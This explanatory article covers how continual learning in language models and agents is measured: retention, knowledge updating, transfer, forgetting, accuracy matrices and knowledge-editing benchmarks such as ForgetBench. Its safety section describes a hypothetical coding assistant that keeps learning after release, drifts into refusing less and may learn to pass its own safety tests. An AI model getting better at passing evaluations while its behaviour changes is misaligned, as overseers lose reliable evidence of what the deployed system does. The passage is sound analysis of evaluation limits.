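# Measuring partial progress in continual learning for language models and agents

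## What continual learning consists of and why its parts are measured separately

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to improve from a sequence of experiences while keeping the useful abilities it already had. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), research in 1989 showed that a neural network could overwrite what it had learned from one task when it learned another, a problem now known as catastrophic forgetting. Work in the 1990s added a broader aim, that earlier learning should make later learning easier. Interest has grown again because companies now sell agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a database. An agent that works in one place for months has many things to learn, as well as needing to avoid forgetting.

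Suppose an agent joins the data team of an online shop, where it answers colleagues' plain-English questions by querying the shop's database. On its first day it reports that a pair of headphones costs $4,999. A colleague explains that the electronics tables record prices in cents, while every other table uses dollars, and the agent corrects its answer. Over the next few months it can still go wrong in four ways.

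A week later someone asks about the headphones again, and the agent again reports $4,999. *Retention* is whether the agent can still use what it learned earlier, after a delay and further learning. A test of retention therefore needs time and other work between the lesson and the question.

In the second month, the team rebuilds the database and stores electronics prices in dollars, like all other prices. The agent still remembers to divide them by 100, so it reports that $50 headphones cost 50 cents. This is a failure of *knowledge updating*, which means replacing a fact or belief that has become false and acting on the new one. These are separate steps, since an agent may state the new rule when asked but still apply the old one in its queries. Good retention doesn't prevent this failure and may make it worse.

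The agent then moves to a warehouse project, where some tables give weights in grams and others in kilograms. It adds them together without checking the units, which it should have learned to do from its work on headphones. *Transfer* is the effect, good or bad, of learning one task on performance at a different task. For example, transfer is negative if the agent divides the warehouse's prices by 100 out of habit and so does worse than a copy that never worked on headphones. Measuring transfer requires comparing the agent with such a copy.

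Finally, the developer trains the agent to build dashboards. The dashboards are good, but the agent's ordinary database queries, which were fine on the first day, now contain errors. *Forgetting* is the unintended loss of an ability or fact because of later learning. Poor retention can have other causes, since the agent may never have written the lesson down, so a tester must check the old ability before and after the new learning to establish forgetting. The standard tool is an accuracy matrix, which records the score on every task after every stage of learning.

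The imaginary shop's database resembles one used in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026). Agents answered 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews in which electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns. The researchers often saw leading systems keep early, mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

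### Weights, persistent state and context

The lesson about cents could be stored in the model's weights, the numbers inside it that are set during training and normally stay fixed once the model is in use. It could also be stored in the context, the text the model can read at one time when producing its next output. A correction in the context affects the next answer without any training, but it disappears when the session ends. Agents therefore also have persistent state, which is whatever they keep outside their weights between tasks, such as notes, stored memories and saved skills.

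A note in a file has no effect until the harness adds it to the model's context. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, builds its context and manages its persistent state. When the headphones question is asked again, the harness has to find the note on cents and include it. If it doesn't, the agent fails a retention test even though the note is still stored.

Most harnesses for long work also perform compaction, which automatically shortens a long history so that work can continue within the context limit. The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, do this as conversations grow. If the summary leaves out the line about cents, the lesson is lost. Until that happens, a conversation that stays open across many tasks works much like a notes file, so the boundary between context and persistent state is not always clear.

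Learning in the weights has its own difficulties. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examined models that learn facts one after another, updating the same weights each time. The models could easily recite a new fact but had more trouble using it. Whether the fact lasted depended on how the researchers trained later ones. Forgetting was sometimes incomplete even when a model stopped giving the right answer, because the probabilities it assigned still showed a trace of the fact.

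*Continual Learning Exam* gives a rule general enough to cover learning in either place:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θₙ stands for the weights and sₙ for the persistent state before update number n. The experience eₙ is what the system has to learn from, such as records of its actions, their results and any corrections. The update procedure Uₙ takes all three and returns new weights and new state. On the agent's first day, the experience consists of the query, the answer of $4,999 and the colleague's correction. If the harness then adds "electronics prices are in cents" to a notes file, s changes and θ stays the same. When the developer trains the agent on dashboards, θ changes. The index n counts updates, and one task may contain several.

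For an agent with frozen weights, the rule reduces to Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). Most deployed agents work this way, as do most agents that researchers test. All 17 combinations of model and harness in *Continual Learning Exam* kept their weights fixed, and Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that learn through their context and stored memories. When someone reports that an agent has learned on the job, it usually means that some stored text has changed.

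The rule doesn't guarantee improvement. The update procedure can save a false lesson as easily as a true one, or delete a good note to make room for a useless one. The procedure can also change, so U has an index. For example, an agent that rewrites its note-taking instructions will learn differently from its next experience. *Continual Learning Exam* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for lasting changes to the process of improvement, not for the ordinary accumulation of knowledge about tasks.

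### Why a high score is not evidence of learning

Suppose one agent answers 80% of the shop's questions correctly in both its first and tenth weeks, while another improves from 40% to 60%. The shop should probably use the first, but only the second shows any sign of having learned. Asawa and colleagues make this point about their own benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems), where a strong system can get a high reward without learning.

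For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI had models play Earthborne Rangers, a complex and fairly obscure card-based game, up to 30 times in a row and encouraged them to take notes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 because they played better from the start. As of July 2026, Epoch saw very little evidence that any of the models improved with practice, so the newer models' higher scores are not evidence that they were better at learning the game.

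A rising score does not prove that a system is learning, because the later questions may be easier. The usual remedy is to run the same system on the same problems, resetting it before each one, and subtract that score from the original. Asawa and colleagues call the difference gain. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents with frozen weights, also compares each agent with the same agent without memory, and it measures retention directly.

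The best system in *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of 600 workplace assignments, arranged in series so that later ones build on earlier ones. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that it does not include the comparison that would isolate knowledge carried from task to task, in which the harness returns to its initial state before each task. The score therefore measures how much of the work the system can do, but learning from earlier tasks may account for much of that or hardly any.

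A control of this kind still yields only one number. A gain of 20 points could come from an agent that remembers everything but never revises it, or from one that adapts within an hour but forgets what it learned by the following week. The practical reason for measuring the parts separately is that the developers of these two agents would need to fix different things.

### Why partial progress matters for safety

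Developers and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities before release, assuming that people will use the same system the testers saw. Epoch AI notes that this assumption becomes less reliable once a system can learn unfamiliar tasks while in use. The system could gain a dangerous ability after release that even well-designed earlier tests could not have detected.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then keeps updating its weights in response to its users. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Most users who object to a refusal have honest purposes, so CodeBot gradually refuses less. After six months, the test report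 no longer describes the system accurately, even though nobody has attacked it. Repeating the tests helps only partly, because CodeBot may also learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

This is a thought experiment, and according to the essay, continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for frontier models as of January 2026. The essay also uses a narrower definition that counts only changes to the weights, because a harmful document can be deleted from an agent's memory, whereas no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That seems a good reason to worry more about weights, but notes still matter, since a test of an agent with an empty notes file may reveal little about the same agent after six months of work.

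These problems can arise before a system is good at every part of continual learning. Retention and some transfer may be enough for it to build up a skill that the testers never saw. An agent that is bad at knowledge updating might keep using a permission that its employer has withdrawn. Forgetting can also affect safety training because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, the weights behind a model's refusals are not separate from those behind its other abilities.

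### One missing breakthrough or several abilities

Much of the public argument treats continual learning as a single capability that AI lacks. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called it a "huge bottleneck" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Another essay, *Continual Learning*, calls it "the missing piece of AGI" and cites a comparison of AI with human cognitive skills that found effectively no progress on long-term memory storage.

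Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the disagreement that followed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems", and Sholto Douglas, a researcher also at Anthropic, predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The two sides disagree about how hard the problem is, but both speak of it as one problem, which the other view denies.

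The best evidence for that other view comes from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which concludes that continual learning "is not a single capability". The paper tested eight learning methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. They included self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour as it learns new material, and a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

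In one experiment the model read company filings year by year, from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. Self-distillation gradually learned a weak signal, and its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. Reinforcement learning reduced accuracy on both past and future years. In a second experiment the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and retain the rest of its knowledge. Reinforcement learning did better, averaging 1.6 points above the untrained model without damaging the model's knowledge of unchanged facts. Under self-distillation the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

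So the method that was better at accumulating knowledge was worse at replacing it. But the experiments used one small model with its reasoning mode switched off and compared methods at a single point in time, so they don't show that the parts of continual learning will advance at different speeds in the larger systems people use.

If a single missing mechanism lies behind all the parts of continual learning, then retention, knowledge updating and transfer should improve together, in the same systems and at about the same time, while forgetting declines. If the parts are separate abilities, they should improve at different times, and the ranking of systems should change from one test to another. For example, an agent might keep its notes in order for months but fail to detect that one of them is out of date. Epoch AI raises a smaller version of the same question by asking whether agents will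 get better at taking notes and at using them simultaneously, or will for a time benefit from other people's notes but be unable to write good ones themselves.

Both patterns can mislead. A generally stronger model may score higher on every test without being better at learning, which would look like the single breakthrough. Comparing each system with a freshly started copy of itself removes much of that effect. Differences in test difficulty can also make one ability look like two. If the retention test is easy and the updating test is hard, a single ability that grows steadily will raise retention scores long before updating scores. A reversal, where one system does better at retention and another does better at updating, is more convincing evidence for separate parts, because a difference in test difficulty alone can't produce it.

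## The accuracy matrix: the standard measures of forgetting and transfer

Most current measures of forgetting and transfer come from one table of scores. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, 2017) noted that researchers who trained a network on a sequence of tasks usually reported only its average performance across them. Readers can't tell from the average whether the network forgot the early tasks or never properly learned the later ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed testing the network on every task after each round of training, including tasks it had already finished and tasks it had not yet started.

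The results fill the accuracy matrix, which has a row for each stage of training and a column for each task. The entry a(i,j) is the score on task j after the system has learned task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks, plus a line for the system before any training:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 25 | 25 |
| After task 1 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| After task 2 | 85 | 80 | 35 |
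| After task 3 | 75 | 60 | 90 |

The diagonal (70, 80, 90) shows the score on each task just after the system learned it. Scores below the diagonal are for tasks learned earlier, and scores above it are for tasks not yet learned.

### Four numbers from one matrix

*Average performance* is the mean of the last row. With T tasks in the sequence:

average performance = mean of a(T,j) over j = 1, …, T

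In the example this is (75 + 60 + 90) / 3 = 75.

*Backward transfer* is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. It compares the final score on each task with the score just after learning it, and it leaves out the last task, which has no later training to affect it:

backward transfer = mean of a(T,j) − a(j,j) over j = 1, …, T−1

Accuracy rose from 70 to 75 on task 1 and fell from 80 to 60 on task 2, so backward transfer is (5 − 20) / 2 = −7.5. In one of the 2017 experiments, an ordinary network learned 20 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. It scored 78% on the first version just after learning it and 45% after learning 19 versions. Backward transfer over the whole sequence was about −20 points.

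*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on a task the system has not yet trained on. If b(j) is the untrained system's score on task j:

forward transfer = mean of a(j−1,j) − b(j) over j = 2, …, T

The system scored 30 on task 2 and 35 on task 3 immediately before learning them, against a baseline of 25, so forward transfer is (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5. The formula does not use the 20 in the top right corner of the trained rows. Learning task 1 lowered the system's score on task 3 from 25 to 20, and learning task 2 then raised it to 35.

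The *forgetting rate* came a year later. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compared the final score on each task with the best score the system had ever reached on it:

forgetting rate = mean of [highest a(i,j) over i = 1, …, T−1] − a(T,j), over j = 1, …, T−1

Accuracy on task 1 peaked at 85 and ended at 75, while accuracy on task 2 peaked at 80 and ended at 60. The forgetting rate is therefore (10 + 20) / 2 = 15, twice the loss measured by backward transfer.

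The disagreement comes entirely from task 1. The system's accuracy on it rose from 70 to 85 while learning task 2, then fell to 75. Backward transfer compares the final accuracy with the initial 70 and gives a gain of 5, while the forgetting rate compares it with the peak of 85 and gives a loss of 10. Chaudhry and colleagues preferred the peak because a measure that uses only the initial and final accuracy can't show an improvement that was later lost.

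Measuring forgetting from a system's peak score can overstate it, because test scores are noisy and the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. A system whose ability never changes will therefore tend to show some forgetting, and testing it more often will tend to increase the amount. When researchers test agents on only a few dozen problems at a time, this effect could account for a large part of the measured forgetting rate.

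### The same average from different learners

Suppose a second system scores 75 on each of the three tasks when it learns it, never exceeds 75 afterwards, and still scores 75 on all three at the end. Its average performance is also 75, but its backward transfer and forgetting rate are both zero. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato advised choosing the model with higher backward and forward transfer when two models have similar averages. On backward transfer, this advice favours the second system.

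That advice may not suit every use. Average performance always equals the mean of the diagonal plus backward transfer times (T−1)/T. For the first system this is 80 − 5 = 75, and for the second it is 75 + 0. So when two systems have the same average, the one with better backward transfer must have scored lower, on average, right after learning each task. Someone who plans to add many more tasks might still prefer the second system, since the first may keep forgetting. The first would be better for someone who mostly needs the newest task, on which it scores 90.

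A method can easily avoid forgetting if it doesn't also have to learn new tasks well. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each task its own small network and did not change it when training on later tasks. On a sequence of rotated digits, this gave backward transfer of zero and average accuracy of 56%. Their method, which keeps some examples from old tasks and alters any update that would increase the error on those examples, reached 86%, with backward transfer of +5 points. Chaudhry and colleagues called the failure to learn new tasks *intransigence*, and measured it as the gap between a(j,j) and the score of a reference model trained jointly on the data from all tasks so far.

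### How the measures moved to language models

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, lists the same four measures as the field's main ones. It also uses two of them, average performance and the forgetting rate, to compare seven training methods on T5-Large, a small and fairly old language model.

The order of the tasks turned out to matter a great deal. The simplest method, which trains on one task after another with no protection for the old ones, averaged 34.5 when the tasks came in one order and 55.8 when the same tasks came in another. A method called O-LoRA, which keeps the weight changes for different tasks from overlapping, moved by only 1.7 points. A single matrix describes one order, so a score from one order says little about a method that is sensitive to it. (*PATH-Bench* (2026) examines the effects of order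 in agents.)

O-LoRA had the lowest forgetting rate over all the conditions, 9.1, but LFPT5, a method based on learned prompts, had the highest average performance. LFPT5 averaged 50.7 with a forgetting rate of 14.8, while O-LoRA averaged 47.9. Chen and colleagues consider backward transfer the better sign that a system combines old and new knowledge, since a system that only keeps its old tasks separate from new ones will score about zero. Unfortunately, their comparison doesn't report backward transfer.

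The names of the measures have stayed more consistent than their definitions. In the survey's formula for forward transfer, b(j) is the score of a model trained only on task j, whereas the 2017 formula used an untrained model. If the model trained only on task j scores 85 for both tasks 2 and 3 of the example, forward transfer is −52.5 instead of +7.5. To get a positive result, a system would have to do better on tasks it has not yet trained on than models trained specifically for them. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a paper on robots, uses the same kind of baseline but subtracts it from the score after learning the task, which gives 0 in the example.

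Papers also define measures of loss differently. *CRAFT* (2026) reports "backward transfer" with the sign reversed, counts any improvement as zero and divides by the total number of tasks, including the last. The example then scores +6.7, where a positive number means forgetting. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) computes its "forgetting rate" from the diagonal instead of the peak, which gives 5 instead of 15. These are all reasonable things to measure, but comparing the numbers across papers requires checking the formulas.

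### Drops between the test points

A matrix with one row per task does not show how accuracy changed while the system was learning each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every training step and found that accuracy on old tasks often collapsed just after a new task began, then partly recovered before the next scheduled test. They named this the *stability gap*.

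In one experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 classes of images, five at a time. It used experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data. After the last task, its average accuracy was 32.9%. But its lowest accuracy on each earlier task since learning it averaged only 0.5%. Testing every 1,000 steps instead of every step would have given 3.6%, so even fairly frequent tests would have missed some of the drop.

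De Lange and colleagues attribute this to the network getting almost no correction from stored examples it already handles well. When a new task starts, the new data alone drives the first few updates, which damage the old abilities. Errors on the stored examples then grow until training begins to repair the damage. If they are right, replay works partly by making the network relearn what it has just lost. The method from the 2017 paper had the same problem, and its gap was larger than replay's in a comparison on handwritten digits.

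The gap also grew as tasks became less alike. When the researchers increased the rotation between successive sets of digits from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while worst-moment accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. A similar dip occurs in language models. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) found that models trained further on medical text got worse at medical questions before they improved, so the dip can affect even the subject of the new training.

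This matters little if a developer finishes training a model before releasing it, but it matters a lot if the system learns while people are using it, because they may be using it when it performs worst. The remedy is to add rows to the matrix. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato pointed out that with enough rows, each column becomes a learning curve. But each added row requires another full round of tests, which is expensive when a single test takes an agent an hour.

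### Learning without separate tasks

Using the matrix also requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins. *Task-Free Continual Learning* (2018) criticized many methods for depending on these boundaries and tried to do without them, for example with a robot learning to avoid collisions as its surroundings changed. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that gradual change undermines the idea of a task.

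The shop's data agent is in this position, because its colleagues ask about headphones, refunds and stock levels in no particular order. Someone could still test it every Friday on a fixed set of questions for each topic and record the scores in rows. Average performance and the peak-based forgetting rate would still make sense, but backward and forward transfer would not, because there is no moment just after or just before the agent learned about refunds. For such cases, De Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the largest drop in score within a set number of consecutive tests.

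Another solution is to use dates as tasks. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 114 successive monthly collections of web pages and tested them on text from different months. The rows and columns of the matrix are then points in time. This suits a model that its developer updates on a schedule, though a month of web pages doesn't correspond to a single skill.

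### Knowledge from before the first row

In 2017 the networks started from random weights, so the untrained baseline was little better than guessing. A language model has already been trained on much of the internet, and outsiders seldom know exactly which text was included. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warned in *TRACE* that models may already have been trained on the older continual-learning tests during instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. A high score on a task that the model has not yet reached in the sequence may therefore come from this earlier exposure rather than from transfer between tasks.

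The model also has many abilities for which the matrix has no column. Researchers commonly add a broad exam such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, and compare scores before and after the whole sequence. But if a model forgets ten answers and learns ten others, its exam score doesn't change. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracks each question separately, counting answers that go from right to wrong as forgetting and answers that go from wrong to right as backward transfer. It also subtracts the changes that guessing would produce, because a model that guesses on two-option questions both times will, on average, go from right to wrong on a quarter of them.

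Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting, far less than they expected from the continual-learning literature. Instruction tuning caused its largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it improved performance in mathematics. Accuracy matrices are usually built from sequences of narrow tasks, so they may overstate how much models forget under the training that developers actually use.

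A lower score doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge, either. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but could still interpret them when they appeared in the input. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. A test that measured only what the models wrote would have shown forgetting almost at once.

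### Facts that a system ought to forget

All four measures treat a higher score on an old test as better, which is wrong when the correct answers have changed. If the shop's agent has learned that electronics prices are now in dollars, but a tester marks it with last month's answer sheet, its successful knowledge update will count as forgetting.

Li and colleagues found a version of this at scale. Mixing old web pages into later training helped their models on fairly stable subjects such as mathematics, but could hurt them on fast-changing ones such as the programming library PyTorch. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, had already split the test into three: facts that don't change, such as Barack Obama's birthplace; facts that have changed, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's football club; and facts that are new. They combined the results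 in a ratio:

points lost on unchanged facts / (points gained on changed facts + points gained on new facts)

A lower ratio is better, and a ratio of 1 means that the model loses about one lasting fact for each fact it gains or corrects. The three separate scores are more useful because the ratio adds changed and new facts together, so a model can do well by learning many new facts without correcting any old ones.

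*Carpe Diem* (2023) tests directly for outdated answers, on which a well-updated model should score close to zero. Most of the methods it examined scored about as high on outdated answers as on current ones. When models had to choose between the two, they picked the outdated answer more than half the time.

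## ForgetBench: how long facts written into a model's weights last

*Knowledge editing* changes a small, chosen part of a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. A developer can update that fact without training the model on a month of new web pages. Editing suits the study of retention because the tester knows which fact went into the weights and how many other changes followed.

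Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the usual procedure. The editing method first finds the layers that most influence the answer. Parts of these layers work like a lookup table: the subject of the question produces a vector called the key, and the layer returns another vector, the value, which steers the model towards an answer. The method works out a value that would produce the new answer, then solves for a change Δ to the layer's weight matrix W:

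choose Δ to minimise λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ hold those of a sample of existing knowledge. The first term measures the error on the new facts, and the second measures the disturbance to the existing knowledge. MEMIT, a widely used method, balances the two. AlphaEdit in effect makes λ₂ infinite, so it allows only changes that don't affect the sampled knowledge.

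Researchers usually check three things right after an edit. *Success* is whether the model gives the new answer to the original question. *Generality* is whether it also gives that answer when the question is reworded. *Locality* is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. For example, an edit that changes Ronaldo's club shouldn't change the model's answer about Lionel Messi's club.

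### Testing each fact by its age

*ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edited models up to 500 times, one fact at a time, and tested them after every ten edits on all the facts edited so far. 500 edits give an accuracy matrix with 50 rows, one per test, and 500 columns, one per fact. Each entry records whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

A fact's age is the number of edits that have followed it. If the researchers ask about the 30th fact after 200 edits, its age is 170. The *forgetting curve* F(Δ) is the share of correct answers among facts of age Δ. Unlike the forgetting rate, it shows when the loss happens. The *half-life* is the age at which the curve first falls to half its starting value. A curve that starts at 90% and first reaches 45% at age 200 has a half-life of 200 edits.

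The benchmark has 6,431 questions of two kinds. One kind covers isolated facts about invented people, such as Donald Rodriguez's age, which is changed from 79 to 22. The other covers a simulated social network where 20 language-model agents interacted for more than 50 rounds. A model then wrote multiple-choice questions about small parts of the network, such as the date one user began following another.

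Gu and colleagues compared four editing methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Besides MEMIT and AlphaEdit, they tested WISE, which keeps edits in separate weights and routes questions to them, and UltraEdit, which is meant for long sequences of edits.

### What the forgetting curves show

On isolated facts, only AlphaEdit worked well enough for its curves to mean much. The other three methods produced the new answer at most 20% of the time even straight after the edit. These are AlphaEdit's results:

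| Model | Correct straight after the edit | Correct on earlier edits | Half-life in edits | Change when reworded, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 56% | 27.5% | 39 | −5.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98% | 73.3% | 236 | −16.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 92% | 88.5% | 452 | −55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100% | 97.9% | over 500 | −93.0 |

Llama-3.1 scored slightly higher than Qwen-2.5 on immediate success, but facts lasted almost twice as long in Qwen-2.5. Immediate success is a poor indicator of retention because it is measured before later edits can interfere. AlphaEdit writes every fact into the same few layers, so the 300th edit alters weights that also hold the fifth fact.

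The averages also somewhat overstate how well the methods perform. The figure for earlier edits gives each of the 50 checkpoints equal weight, including the first few, when no fact was old. If all fact ages are weighted equally instead, AlphaEdit's accuracy on Llama-3.1 falls from 73% to 51%.

Half-lives require even more careful interpretation, because the starting point of each curve is measured from only 50 answers and a method that learns almost nothing can still have a long half-life. WISE has a half-life of 82 edits on Llama-3.1, but it got only one of those 50 answers right.

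The curves also do not show the effect of age alone. A fact can reach age 400 only in a model that has had at least 400 edits, whereas new facts appear at every checkpoint. The old end of the curve therefore comes entirely from heavily edited models, which may be failing at everything, as some were. When asked for a person's age, one produced a row of commas. On Llama-3 8B, only 31% of the words AlphaEdit's models produced were recognisable, so the half-life of 39 probably reflects general damage as well as forgetting.

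One remedy is to compare old and new facts in the same final model. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for models that handle images as well as text. After ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples), the last quarter of the edits scored considerably higher than the first quarter, which indicates forgetting. WISE scored about equally low on both quarters, so losing older edits specifically does not explain its low final score. Another remedy, used in *HiEdit* (2026), is to track the same first 500 facts through sequences of up to 20,000 edits.

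### Keeping a fact and recognising the question

The last column of the table shows the more worrying result. With AlphaEdit, DeepSeek-R1 answered almost every original question correctly, however old the fact, but only about 5% of reworded ones. The rewordings were simple, such as changing "How old is Benjamin White?" to "What is Benjamin White's age?" The model had retained something closer to a response to specific wording than knowledge of a fact about a person.

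Gu and colleagues call this a tension between retention and generalisation. Across the four models, the rewording penalty grows as AlphaEdit's retention improves. The other methods show small penalties on isolated facts, but mainly because they gave so few correct answers to begin with.

Results on the social-network questions suggest that the tension can be avoided. On DeepSeek-R1, UltraEdit kept 75.5% of earlier edits and lost 2.2 points under rewording, while AlphaEdit kept 78.4% and lost 32.7 points. UltraEdit's half-lives ranged from 202 to 458 edits across the four models. Accuracy even rose overall as edits aged for AlphaEdit and UltraEdit on Qwen-2.5 and for AlphaEdit on DeepSeek-R1.

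Gu and colleagues suggest that connected facts give a model more than one route to an answer. They may be right, but the question format is a simpler possible explanation. These questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25%, and WISE's 26% to 28% on the two Llama models may be little better than guessing. The rewording also leaves the options and their letters unchanged, so much of the text stays the same. The two sets of questions differ in too many ways to show that connections between facts protect them.

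Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their data is synthetic and that they tested only one kind of update, editing. Because the people and events are invented, the edits did not have to replace anything the models had firmly learned, so the results concern retention more than knowledge updating. And a developer who trains a model on a month of news makes one broad update, which may do quite different damage from 500 narrow edits.

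### Longer sequences of edits

Gu and colleagues stopped at 500 edits because most of their combinations of model and method deteriorated badly beyond that. Liu and colleagues argued in November 2026 that much of this deterioration comes from how the methods handle a sequence of edits. On Llama-3 8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed by about 2,000 edits when facts arrived one at a time, but writing 10,000 facts in a single batch still worked.

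The difference arises because MEMIT, in its usual sequential form, computes each edit without regard to earlier ones. The total change to the weights can then grow in proportion to the number of edits. With methods that also protect earlier edits, it can still grow with the logarithm of that number. Liu and colleagues derived an update rule that keeps a running summary of all past edits and gives the same weights as making all the edits in one large batch, so the total change stays within a fixed limit. The exact match holds for a single layer, or for several layers edited independently.

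With this rule, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer for 98.8% of edits after 1,000 and 91.3% after 10,000, on a standard set of counterfactual statements. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam, went from 72.5% to 70.5%. But it gave the new answer to only about half of the reworded questions throughout, and locality was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. The new rule largely stops edits from fading, but they still often fail to carry over to reworded questions. The low locality also shows that a steady MMLU score is poor evidence that neighbouring facts are safe.

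### Whether conclusions change with the fact

If a model is edited to say that a woman is a citizen of Japan, its answer about who her head of state is should change too, even though that fact wasn't edited directly. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, a 2023 paper, introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test for such consequences and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Putting the new fact in the model's context worked better.

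Later methods have improved only partly. *SUIT* (2025) reports tests of AlphaEdit on 100 separate edits. The edited model always gave the new answer when the question used another name for the same subject. It correctly answered 48% of the questions that required combining the new fact with one it already knew, and 21% of those that tested other logical consequences. With MEMIT, the corresponding figures were 26% and 19%.

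*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers the most convincing account of why. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that depended on those facts. The fair baseline is 51% to 54%, the share of matching questions about their original facts that the unedited models answered correctly. All of these tests required the models to answer without writing out their reasoning.

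To answer the head-of-state question, a model has to identify the country partway through its layers so that later layers can look up who leads it. Shi found that fine-tuning mostly changes what the model is ready to output at the end. In the middle layers, the model's representation of "the country she is a citizen of" still resembles its representation of the old country. When Shi replaced it with the model's own representation of the new country, accuracy on one form of the questions rose from at most 28% to about 55% on Qwen2.5-7B. The model could still draw the conclusion, but the new fact wasn't available in the middle layers, where it was needed.

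In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure when edits were made to the later layers, and called it "hopping too late". They also found that edited models sometimes gave the new answer whatever the question. Shi saw this too. Between a quarter and just over half of the wrong answers were the edited fact itself, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a person.

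Shi's remedy adds a training term that pulls the middle-layer representation towards the new country. This raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%, above what the models achieved with their original knowledge. But each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement survives later edits.

*EngramEdit* (2026) did test a long sequence. It stored updated facts in a memory that the model reads from as it generates text. When the model reasoned in writing, it used the updated facts correctly nearly three times as often as with the best competing method. Each written step gives the model another chance to look up the new fact. An updated fact can therefore change the conclusions that depend on it, but a correct answer to a direct question about the fact is no evidence that those conclusions have changed.

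### Limiting the damage to older knowledge

Updates can also harm what the model knew before any edits. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this harm to storing all knowledge in the same weights. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a million-slot memory replaces part of one layer. The model reads only a few slots for each piece of text, and sparse memory fine-tuning updates only some of those.

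Updating every slot the model reads still causes a lot of forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore scores each slot:

score = (slot's share of reads on the new text) × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample (1,000 here), and b is the number of those batches in which the model uses the slot. A slot scores highly if the model uses it often for the new fact and rarely for other text. For each fact, training changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

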